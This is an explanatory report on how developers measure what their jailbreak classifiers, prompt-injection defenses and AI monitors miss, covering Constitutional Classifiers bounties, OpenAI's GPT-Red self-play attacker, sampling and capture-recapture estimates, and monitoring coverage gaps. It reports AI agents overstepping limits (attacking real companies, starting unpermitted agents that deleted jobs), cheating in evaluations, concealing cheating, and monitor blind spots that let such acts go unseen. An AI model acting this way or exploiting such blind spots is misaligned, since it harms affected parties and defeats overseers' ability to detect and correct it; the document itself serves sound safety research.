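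He and colleagues also propose a defense, against which adaptive attacks succeeded on average 2.9% of the time on one model and 3.8% on the other. They tested it more seriously than most of the twelve designers had tested theirs, but they also chose the attacks, and designers' claims about their own defenses have a poor record. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 defense configurations for agents that use websites. An attacker that knew how each defense worked and had at most ten rounds of revision succeeded about 92% of the time on average.

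### Three tests of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a useful case because the company tested the first generation both on synthetic attacks and against outsiders who could adapt. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote the harmful and harmless requests and answers used in training from a list of rules about what to permit. Anthropic also translated and paraphrased these or rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and used another model to generate new attacks.

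| | Synthetic test | Bug bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Anthropic's own pipeline | 183 active participants | 339 participants |
| Effort | A fixed set of attacks | More than 3,000 hours over two months | About 3,700 hours over one week |
| What counted as a break | Each attack that got a harmful answer | One strategy that answers all ten questions | One strategy that answers all eight questions |
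| Result | 4.4% succeeded, against 86% without the classifiers | None found | One found |

The synthetic test was careful for its kind and included 5,681 attacks that used methods absent from the training data, some of them entirely new. The classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. They raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues may have raised the score slightly by choosing the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many of their own test attacks as possible within a limit on false positives.

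The bug bounty came closer to measuring the worst case, because participants could adapt their attacks and earn up to $15,000. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's. But the bounty tested an earlier prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result doesn't show that a usable version would be as robust. The synthetic test doesn't show this either, because it involved no adaptive attacker.

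Sharma and colleagues found that no single method of disguise in their synthetic set got answers to all ten of the set's questions. They took this as a sign that the improved classifiers would also resist universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every harmful question in a field. A public challenge in February 2025 tested this resistance with questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline universal one.

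That is consistent with the 4.4%. One person found a universal jailbreak during a week with more than 300,000 conversations, so the average attempt may well have had little chance of succeeding. The synthetic test measured how often attacks from one pipeline succeed. It did not estimate how long determined people would need to find a strategy that works every time. The result also depended on the length of the challenge, since Anthropic would have reported no breaks if it had planned five days instead of seven.

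Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a criminal could learn only by trying to follow it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, while in real use it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them. Both differences affect the resources available to the attacker, so the challenge shows what attackers can achieve in 3,700 hours with unusually good feedback and no response from the defender.

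### Measuring the effort instead

If testers expect to break every defense eventually, the useful result is how much work it took. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But for biological misuse, finding one took 40 times as much expert time for one model as for another released six months earlier. A test that recorded only whether a jailbreak existed would have given both models the same result.

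Cunningham and colleagues reported how much effort testers needed to get past several generations of Anthropic's classifiers. They counted the strategies that got answers to more than five of eight target questions. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the older system, or 0.019 per thousand. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, and testers estimated that finding each of those took 27 hours on average. On the final system, testers found one strategy that got more than five answers in 198,000 queries, or 0.005 per thousand.

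This apparent improvement, nearly fourfold, is based on a single discovery. If the final system had been as weak as the old one, testers would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one weakness in that many queries. The company also changed the questions and the bounty terms between systems. The new classifiers are probably stronger, since they were designed to fix weaknesses found in the old ones, but we can't tell how much stronger from the discovery rates alone.

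A figure for human effort can also go out of date once someone automates the work. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) presented what they believe is the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. Developers now report machine effort too. OpenAI says it spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip searching automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6's safeguards. Even with this much computation, which attacks can be ruled out depends on how good the search was.

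### How GPT-Red trains against its defenders

OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, is the strongest case so far for attacks that a developer generates itself. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, using about as much computing power as it spends on the reinforcement learning of a main GPT-5 model. The method is self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defenders train at the same time. Each round goes as follows:

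1. The system picks an ordinary task, a defender to carry it out, a place where an outsider could have planted text, and a goal for the attacker, such as stealing data.
2. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, sees what happens and submits a final attack.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider couldn't reach.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
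5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its task. Training then updates both.

As the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find others, whereas a static test set gets easier as the defense improves. The search also responds to the particular defender, which corrects one of the older mistakes. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI used many defenders. When the researchers trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, the attacks it found for one didn't always work on the others.

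GPT-Red was good at attacking systems it hadn't trained on. OpenAI had it attack an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office, and GPT-Red achieved all three objectives, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It also did much better than people on scenarios from a 2025 public prompt-injection competition. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, gives OpenAI's figures as 84% for GPT-Red and 13% for human testers. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack GPT-Red wouldn't consider, and an average over many competitors doesn't show what the best of them could do.

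### Which attacks tested GPT-5.6

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The defense here is the model's own resistance to injected instructions rather than a separate monitor, but the same question about testing applies. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injections, where the attack comes in the user's own message. OpenAI calls this its hardest benchmark of that kind. The tests Wallace and colleagues describe differ in who made the attacks and whether the attacker could adapt to GPT-5.6.

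| | Attacks by GPT-Red | Attacks by people |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before the test | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set | GPT-5.6 resisted all the attacks from the 2025 competition |
| Adapted to GPT-5.6 | Fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded | No result |

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half as a fixed test set. It also held back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of coding agents. GPT-5.6 grew more resistant on all of these tests during training, so it had learned more than how to resist the particular attacks it practiced on. The lowest scores are less alarming than they look, because OpenAI selected the attacks for their strength and some of the grading was wrong or ambiguous.

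In the adaptive test, GPT-Red had repeated access to each model and developed new attacks against it in scenarios like those of the 2025 competition. Its success rate fell with each new GPT model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. The test left out OpenAI's other safeguards, so a real attacker would face more obstacles. But that rate is an average over attempts, and an attacker who can try many times needs to succeed only once.

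The perfect score on human attacks may only mean that the attacks are out of date, as with the fixed attacks on GPT-5 Mini. The competitors wrote the human attacks in 2025 for older models, and OpenAI reran them on GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also improved on Tensor Trust, a public benchmark of attacks from an online game, but those attacks were fixed too. Wallace and colleagues report no test in which people studied GPT-5.6 and changed their attacks in response.

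### Robust, or fitted to a sparring partner

GPT-Red helped train GPT-5.6 and was also the only adaptive attacker in these tests. Training against one attacker can improve a model's resistance to attacks in general or just to that attacker's methods, and testing against the same attacker can't separate the two. The largest gain that Wallace and colleagues highlight has this ambiguity. Resistance to one kind of direct attack that GPT-Red had discovered rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

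There are good reasons to think much of the improvement is general. The gains extended to an area of work that OpenAI had left out of training, and training against many defenders gave GPT-Red a wider range of attacks. In smaller experiments, self-play also produced more robust defenders than training against an attacker that didn't learn. This agrees with older research on images. Nasr and colleagues note that training on a fixed collection of attacks never held up there, but training against new attacks, generated by a search at each step, produced real robustness.

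They add that the robustness covered only the space of attacks that the search explored. GPT-Red's search has known limits. It could usually change only one tool response or a few unimportant files, and OpenAI says it has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks. It may also have limits that nobody has noticed, because GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and could share some of GPT-5.6's blind spots.

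Testing GPT-5.6 against an attacker with a different origin could largely settle whether its robustness gains are general or specific to GPT-Red. The attacker could be a group of experienced people or a model from another developer, with the same access to GPT-5.6 and a comparable budget. If the new attacker also succeeded less than 4% of the time, the gains would be general, but if it succeeded 40% of the time, most of the apparent robustness would be specific to GPT-Red.

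Until someone runs that test, GPT-Red's successes should count for more than its failures. A self-generated attack that beats a defense exposes a real weakness, and it lowers the upper bound on worst-case recall just as much as an outsider's attack would. When GPT-Red fails against a model trained on its attacks, part of the reason may be that the model learned to resist GPT-Red in particular.

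## Estimating what a monitor misses in real use

All of these tests start from attacks the tester already knows. A developer can also start from real traffic and look for attacks the monitor missed. The attacks in that traffic are real, but nobody has a complete list of them.

### Why misses stay hidden

Suppose a monitor reads a million transcripts in a month and flags 1,000. Staff read all 1,000 and confirm 80 attacks, so they know that 8% of the flags are correct. Recall is

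recall = 80 / (80 + b)

where b is the number of attacks among the 999,000 transcripts that nobody read. If b is 0, recall is 100%. If b is 720, recall is 10%, and the staff see exactly the same flags and the same 80 attacks.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. It occurs when doctors give a definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly to patients whose first test was positive. Most sick people with a negative first test never get a diagnosis, so they drop out of the calculation and the first test looks more sensitive than it is.

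Checking a sample of unflagged transcripts removes the bias only if the calculation accounts for the fraction read. Suppose the monitor catches 80 attacks and misses 80, so its true recall is 50%, and staff read a random tenth of the unflagged transcripts. They should find about 8 of the missed attacks. Counting only those 8 as misses gives a recall of 80/88, or 91%. But each of the 8 represents ten attacks in the unflagged traffic, so the correct estimate is 80/160, or 50%.

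### Reading a random sample

Random review has a big advantage over the other remedies because it doesn't require guessing where the missed attacks are. But it takes a lot of staff time. In the example, staff would have to read about 100,000 transcripts, and because they would find only 8 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for recall would still run from about 34% to 70%.

Finding no attacks is even less informative. If staff read n random unflagged transcripts and find none, they can be 95% confident that the rate of missed attacks is below about 3/n. With 3,000 transcripts the limit is 0.1%, so the monitor could still have missed up to 999 attacks, and its recall could be as low as 7%. To show that recall was at least 80%, staff would have to read well over 100,000 transcripts without finding an attack.

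A developer can reduce the work by reading a larger share of the transcripts that scored just below the threshold. Staff might read one in ten of those and one in a thousand of the rest, then count each attack they find as 10 or 1,000 attacks, respectively. This works well if most misses are near the threshold. But attacks that fool the monitor completely get the lowest scores, and finding just one of them would add 1,000 to the estimate.

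The reader also has to recognize an attack. In its assessment of the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says that its offline monitor would probably have missed one of them if the model hadn't written about the harm it caused. The company suggests that the harm may be hard to identify from the transcript alone, which would be a problem for human readers too.

People can make the same mistake as the monitor. During another of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while attacking real systems, and this reasoning led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. In July, Anthropic's staff also concluded that the model had believed it was in a simulation. They later decided that the model's stated beliefs alone didn't justify such strong claims.

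Developers can measure how much their reviewers miss by planting known attacks in the random sample. If reviewers recognize 60% of the planted attacks, the 8 real attacks they found imply that the monitor missed about 133 attacks instead of 80, and its estimated recall falls from 50% to about 38%. This correction assumes that reviewers recognize real attacks as often as planted ones, but real ones may be harder to recognize.

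### Comparing two detectors

A cheaper method uses a second way of finding incidents, such as reports from staff. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of a later catch have marks. This is called capture-recapture. Let n1 be the number of incidents the monitor finds, n2 the number staff find, and m the number found by both. The estimated total is

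N = n1 · n2 / m

The formula treats the incidents staff found as a fair sample of all incidents. The monitor caught a share m/n2 of that sample, so it should have caught the same share of the total, giving n1/N = m/n2. Suppose the monitor finds 100 incidents and staff find 20, of which the monitor also found 16. The estimated total is 125 and the monitor's estimated recall is 80%. Together they found 104 incidents, so both missed about 21.

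Now suppose that all 20 of the staff's incidents are among the monitor's 100. The formula gives a total of 100 × 20 / 20 = 100, and a recall of 100%. But if the monitor and the staff both missed another 100 subtle incidents, the data would be the same, even though the true total would be 200 and the true recall 50%. Allowing for chance doesn't help much, because the usual 95% confidence interval for 20 out of 20 is 83% to 100%, which excludes 50%.

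The estimate fails because it assumes that staff are equally likely to notice an incident whether or not the monitor caught it. Let k be how many times more likely they are to notice one that it caught. Then

estimated odds of a catch = k × true odds of a catch

If estimated recall is 80%, the estimated odds are 4 to 1. If k is 4, the true odds are 1 to 1 and true recall is 50%. k is usually above 1 because obvious incidents are easier for both people and monitors to notice. It can also be below 1, for example if the security team deals with flagged incidents before other staff can see them. In that case, the formula underestimates recall. k can't be estimated from the overlap, because that would require knowing about incidents that neither detector found.

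A good second detector therefore fails for different reasons than the monitor does. Another language model reading the same transcript isn't ideal, since models share mistakes. Network logs and security alerts are better because a model's explanation of its actions can't affect them. Even changing what a monitor reads can help. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning from the monitor's input, the monitor flagged about 50% of its actions, up from about 1%. But reading the reasoning greatly improved recall in OpenAI's training run, so a developer could reasonably run one monitor with it and another without it.

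### What OpenAI's employees reported

OpenAI has said that its monitor of internal agents flags every transcript that employees independently flagged. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehavior. OpenAI's result means that m equals n2 in the formula, as in the example where the monitor misses half of all incidents.

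The number of employee reports matters too. Even if employees were an unbiased second detector, a monitor that caught all of three reported cases could have a recall as low as 29%, the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval. If it caught all of 100 reported cases, the lower bound would be above 96%. More reports reduce the uncertainty due to chance but don't correct for employees' tendency to notice obvious cases.

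The check is still worth running because a failure would reveal a real miss that the developer could investigate. It would be more useful if OpenAI also published how employees found each case. An employee who notices strange text in a transcript is doing something close to what the monitor does. A report from an employee who found a corrupted experiment and traced it back to an agent would be better evidence about subtle misbehavior.

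Damage can also reveal incidents that no monitor could have flagged. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an article on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes one that Anthropic reported. An employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no record of what the agent did. A check limited to logged transcripts would miss this incident.

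### From a flag to a person

Companies usually monitor internal agents offline, meaning that they review actions after the agent has taken them. A flag is only one step in this process. The monitor has to read the transcript in the first place, later filters have to keep the flag, and a person has to recognize the problem. The share of attacks that lead to a response is

share acted on = c × r × s × h

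where c is the share of attacks the monitor reads, r is its recall on those, s is the share of its correct flags that survive the filters, and h is the share of the remaining cases that reviewers escalate. With made-up values of 60%, 90%, 70% and 90%, the result is 34%. A developer who published only r would report 90%.

GovAI mainly criticizes Anthropic for publishing how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks reach human review, so outsiders can't calculate r × s. GovAI concludes that nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can assess how effective their offline monitoring is overall, and it knows of no other company that has published anything on the subject.

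It recommends that companies report the fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the fraction of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the fraction of those that reviewers escalate. These correspond roughly to c, r × s and h. Companies should also report how long it takes to detect an attack, because a correct flag may come too late to prevent harm. Their synthetic attacks should resemble the real attacks they fear, since otherwise the review and escalation figures mean little.

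Planting synthetic attacks in live traffic is a practical way to estimate what a monitor misses in real use. As in the EU's tests of banks, the people being tested shouldn't know which cases are planted. The planted attacks can reveal filters that discard the monitor's correct flags and reviewers who dismiss them, which testing only the monitor would not.

Reviewers sometimes dismiss correct flags as false positives. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this happening in a related process, where automated monitors flag training environments that reward cheating and people decide what to do about them. As a result, some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

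### Coverage in Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assessed whether the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe. It rated the risk from sabotage by the models as very low but not negligible. It counted internal monitoring among the main protections, along with security controls and tests for dangerous goals. The monitoring included automatic offline review of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and checks on proposed code changes.

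The August report gave much more detail about coverage. According to ai.rud.is, the company used two monitors on internal traffic and sampled some kinds of traffic far more heavily than others.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
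| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage filtered out false positives and passed about 50 cases a week to researchers. Anthropic acknowledged that the monitoring didn't cover all of its agents.

The sampling rate strongly affects whether a monitor catches anything. Suppose an attack has 150 actions and the monitor flags half of the actions it reads. If it reads a random 25% of actions, it is almost certain to flag at least one, but if it reads 0.2%, the chance is only 14%. If it flags only 1% of the actions it reads, the chance is 31% at the higher sampling rate and 0.3% at the lower one. These figures assume that flags on different actions are independent, which is probably too optimistic. The filters and reviewers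 could also still discard a flag.

These figures matter for the overall risk rating because the argument for low risk rests partly on the company having found no severe misbehavior. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% estimate that its agents have attempted something severe, then finds nothing. If it would have detected such an attempt 90% of the time, the estimate falls to 1.1%. With the 34% detection rate from the earlier example, it falls only to 6.8%.

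The August report also argues that a model set on causing harm would probably try more than once, so some attempts would happen where a monitor could catch them. This is reasonable if attempts are spread across well-monitored systems, but repeated attempts don't make detection more likely if they all happen in the same blind spot. Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents involved seven runs, including four that attacked the same company, and all took place in tests built by one outside partner. Nobody noticed any of them until Anthropic began searching in July.

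In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low. After the incidents, it extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, so the sampling rates in the table are out of date.

### What METR's reviews accepted and questioned

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's separate sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR was less convinced by some of the evidence, particularly the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

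Anthropic relied heavily on synthetic scenarios, including honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. In some, the model acted as a monitor and could choose to overlook bad behavior by another copy of itself. METR expects that models can recognize such scenarios as artificial, which would make good behavior in them weaker evidence about real use. Anthropic's assessment also missed some mild misbehavior that appeared elsewhere, and METR thinks there could be more. These tests measure a model's behavior rather than a monitor's recall, but they share a weakness with monitor tests built from unrealistic attacks.

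METR also questioned a test of how well Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic had treated the result as roughly the most the model could do, but METR expected that more training could raise the score. Anthropic then told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. This slightly eased METR's worry about the model but left it slightly more concerned that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

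METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. An early version of the same model had broken into outside systems during a test in January, but Anthropic didn't discover this until August. This shows that serious incidents can go unnoticed for months, so a few weeks without a known one is only modest reassurance. The January incident doesn't contradict METR's statement, which was about the released model in public use.

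In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the report, so it didn't independently test the monitors. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's check.

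METR had much more access for its November review of a different part of the report, on AI that speeds up research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models available in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings aren't about monitoring, but similar access could help outsiders estimate what a monitor misses. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has access similar to an employee's. With enough access to transcripts, such a team could read a random sample of those the monitor didn't flag and publish the result, which would be more informative than another review of the company's report.

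### Real incidents as test cases

A developer that finds a real incident can run its monitors on the transcript. Anthropic did this with three of the four incidents. It tested its offline monitor and the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run.

| Incident | Offline monitor | Auto-mode classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 uploads a malicious software package | Missed it | Would have denied 66% of actions |
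| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | Flagged it | Would have denied 55% of actions |
| An internal research model breaks into outside systems | Flagged it | Would have denied 7% of actions |

The offline monitor failed on one incident and the auto-mode classifier mostly failed on another, so using both would have given better protection than either alone. Anthropic thinks the auto-mode classifier did badly on the internal model because the classifier is instructed not to block the intended activities of a security exercise, and this attack looked much like an ordinary exercise.

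The classifiers Anthropic uses to stop customers from carrying out cyberattacks would have blocked all three. But the classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, before any of the models had done anything wrong, probably because the instructions described an offensive security exercise. Even when Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the classifiers flagged more than 40% of turns, many of them before the model reached the internet. The company doesn't use these classifiers in cybersecurity tests because they would flag too much legitimate work. Their perfect recall here is therefore not evidence that they can distinguish a model attacking a real company from one doing the exercise it was given.

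Anthropic also says its new real-time monitors reliably catch this behavior. But it built them in response to the incidents, so their success here doesn't show how well they would do on new incidents.

### The incident that an earlier scan left out

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents on July 30, after a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts. The company found the fourth in August. If the July scan had included the January transcript and classified it as harmless, missing the fourth incident would be a case of poor recall.

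Anthropic explains this differently. The scan was meant to cover transcripts in which Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. The company used an AI agent to find those transcripts quickly, but the agent missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. Staff came across that set while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found the incident when they scanned it. The failure was therefore one of coverage (c), not recall (r), because the original scan never included the transcript of the incident.

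Testing the scanner on more synthetic attacks, however realistic, could not have revealed the problem. To find it, a developer would have needed to compare the list of scanned transcripts with an independent record of every test it had run.

Anthropic then ran the search of 481 million transcripts mentioned earlier, which also covered training environments, logs from agents working under other agents, and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Its first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The search found the four known incidents again, which is reassuring about incidents of the same kind. But even if those four were a random sample, finding all of them would be compatible with a recall as low as 40%, and they weren't a random sample, because Anthropic designed the search after seeing them.

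A letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes that the earliest incident known at the time had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic did not start looking until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The fourth incident had gone undetected for about seven months. Anthropic says that it had overlooked evaluations in its earlier work on monitoring, especially those run by third parties, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of their transcripts after the fact.

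Another rescan in 2026 followed a much longer gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Their recall on those 133 million exchanges was therefore zero, regardless of how they scored in tests. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged.

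Anthropic later ran a prompted monitor over the transcripts it still had. The monitor flagged 62 transcripts that weren't from deliberate testing, and the company found no concerning misuse in them. This makes widespread, obvious misuse unlikely. But verification bias applies to the rescan too, because people reviewed only the transcripts the new monitor flagged, and it couldn't flag those the company no longer had.

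### A monitor for cheating in UK tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has used a monitor to estimate how often models cheat in its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, so these are natural cases. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time.

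AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false positives. To estimate how much the monitor missed, it then tested it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. Like employees' reports, these examples probably include too many obvious cases, so the monitor may miss more than the test suggests. AISI therefore treats its results as lower bounds on how often models tried to cheat.

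Whether a monitor's count really is a lower bound also depends on false positives. Let p be the true share of runs with cheating, R the monitor's recall and f its false positive rate. The share it flags is R × p + f × (1 − p), so

p = (share flagged − f) / (R − f)

Suppose the monitor flags 10% of runs and has a recall of 80%. If its false positive rate is 0.5%, the true share is about 12%, so 10% is a lower bound. If its false positive rate is 3%, the true share is about 9%, so 10% is too high. AISI reduced false positives first, which makes it more plausible to interpret its flagged share as a lower bound.

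AISI also tried asking the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. This was a poor second detector, because the models didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off an alert in AISI's ordinary security system, which didn't depend on the model's account of its actions.

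## Building test sets that predict real recall better

Developers will keep making most of their own test attacks, and how they make them can strongly affect the measured miss rate. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that OpenAI formerly used in production in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*. On the same tasks, the monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of attacks, depending on how the red team produced them. They argue that a developer who cites such a figure as evidence about deployment should explain why those attacks are informative, and that nobody yet knows how to do this convincingly. Six changes to test design would make the explanation easier, though none is enough by itself.

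### Holding out whole sources

A developer can keep a monitor from getting credit for recognizing a source by using every attack from that source only for testing, as Fomin did with whole datasets. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) does the same with kinds of attack. The researchers sorted attacks on AI agents into seven families and tested each family on detectors that had seen no example of it in training or in their prompts. They also held out the harmless runs from the same machines, so a detector couldn't do well just by recognizing the machine.

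The developer needs several sources and must retrain the monitor for each one, each time with less data than the final version will have. Held-out attacks can also get back into the training data through public datasets. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) searched the training data of two prompt-injection detectors for copies of well-known test attacks. Too little was published about the other detectors in the study to check them, and the search could find only exact copies, so the real overlap may be larger than it found.

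Near-copies cause a similar problem. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a published set of jailbreaks that all make the same underlying request and differ mainly in the text added to it. A random split of that set would put the same request in both the training and test sets. The researchers built a new version with 850 distinct requests.

Holding out sources shows how much recall drops on a source the monitor hasn't seen. But the developer already has all of these sources, and real attacks may differ from them more than the sources differ from one another.

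### Matching harmless cases to the attacks

If one model produced the attacks and another the harmless runs, a monitor can score well by telling the models apart, as Lin and colleagues' probes did. Ideally, the test set pairs every attack with an honest run of the same task by the same model, so the monitor can't use the model or the task as a clue.

Matching each hacking run with an honest run on the same task roughly doubles the number of runs, and it is impossible for tasks on which the model always hacks. Matched runs also can't be used to estimate how many false alarms to expect in ordinary traffic, which contains many other tasks. The developer therefore needs a second sample of harmless traffic to set the threshold.

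Matching doesn't remove differences in the instructions. If a prompt told the model to hack, the prompt's wording may still affect the transcript, and the matched honest transcript won't show that effect.

### Saving natural exploits and splitting by date

Once a developer has used a natural exploit to train the monitor, choose its prompt or set its threshold, testing on that exploit no longer shows how well the monitor handles new cases. A developer who finds 40 natural exploits will want to use them this way, but keeping them for the final test avoids this problem.

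The drawback is that the monitor's builders can't learn from their best examples. After a serious incident, leaving a known weakness in place to protect a test would be hard to justify. A reasonable compromise is to fix serious cases immediately and reserve a random share of the rest for testing, but this makes a small sample smaller. If recall is around 60%, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points with 40 exploits and 21 with 20.

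The final test also works only once, since the builders will respond to the result. Natural exploits come from earlier models, and the people or monitors that found them may have missed the subtle ones.

Splitting by date means training on older attacks and testing on newer ones. A random split lets the monitor train on attacks that appeared later than some of those it is tested on. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) compared a detector trained only on the first month of data with one retrained every week. At two low false positive rates, the detector without retraining caught 98.0% and 95.8% of jailbreaks, and the retrained one caught 99.8% and 99.7%. Average recall was only slightly lower without retraining, but the share of missed jailbreaks was many times higher.

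A split by date requires reliable dates and keeps the newest attacks out of training. It tests the monitor only on kinds of change that have already happened, so a developer can't use it to predict how the monitor will handle a completely new method.

### Freezing the monitor and hiring outsiders

Freezing the monitor means fixing its weights, prompt and threshold before anyone writes the test attacks, so the developer can't pick the version that happens to do best on them. The threshold is easy to overlook. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses the same threshold for all its datasets because a deployed detector wouldn't know which dataset an attack came from.

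The main drawback of freezing the monitor is delay, because a developer who updates it every week will often get results for a version no longer in use. Freezing also doesn't help if the attack writers overlook the same kinds of attack as the builders, which is the reason to commission attacks from outsiders.

METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic gave the company transcripts of covert attacks and a small test set on devising attack strategies. METR said that Anthropic had already patched some of the weaknesses it found and that none severely undermined the main claims in the company's sabotage report. Other outside teams have started similar work. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot campaign against Claude Code's auto mode, run partly to learn how to run such campaigns.

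Outside testing takes weeks of skilled work and access to confidential systems. To measure recall this way, the developer has to ask the testers for every serious attempt, including those the monitor caught.

### Measuring how real a test looks

These remedies don't directly address whether a test looks like a test. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) introduces a way to measure this for audits of coding agents. In an audit by Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, one model invents a scenario, plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's commands. Kissane and colleagues paired each audit transcript with a real one and asked a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the audit. If audits and real transcripts were indistinguishable,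 it would average 50%.

The win rate was 4.6% across 50 audits, ten for each of five scenarios in which a coding agent had to fix a bug but one of the tests was impossible to pass. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor had a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to use instead of inventing its own. The judge then flagged audits as "too clean" much less often, although it flagged slightly more inconsistencies in command results.

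Realistic materials didn't help when the scenario itself was suspicious. In an audit where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with the library. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the library brought it to 19.3%. Even when comparing real transcripts with one another, the judge tended to rate those with harmful requests as less realistic.

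More realism didn't significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 hacked. That is mildly reassuring about the older audits, but the researchers warn that results could be very different for other models and tasks.

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried two other methods. They had the tested model criticize each of the auditor's messages before the auditor sent it, which raised the win rate from 10% to 26% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% on Claude Opus 4.8. In coding audits, running the tested model inside real agent software raised the win rate from 9% to 21% on Sonnet 4.6. Each model judged its own audits, and the more capable ones were harder to fool. Making the audits more realistic also caused some of them to drift from the behavior they were supposed to test. On GPT-5.5, the score for staying on topic fell from 0.88 to 0.73.

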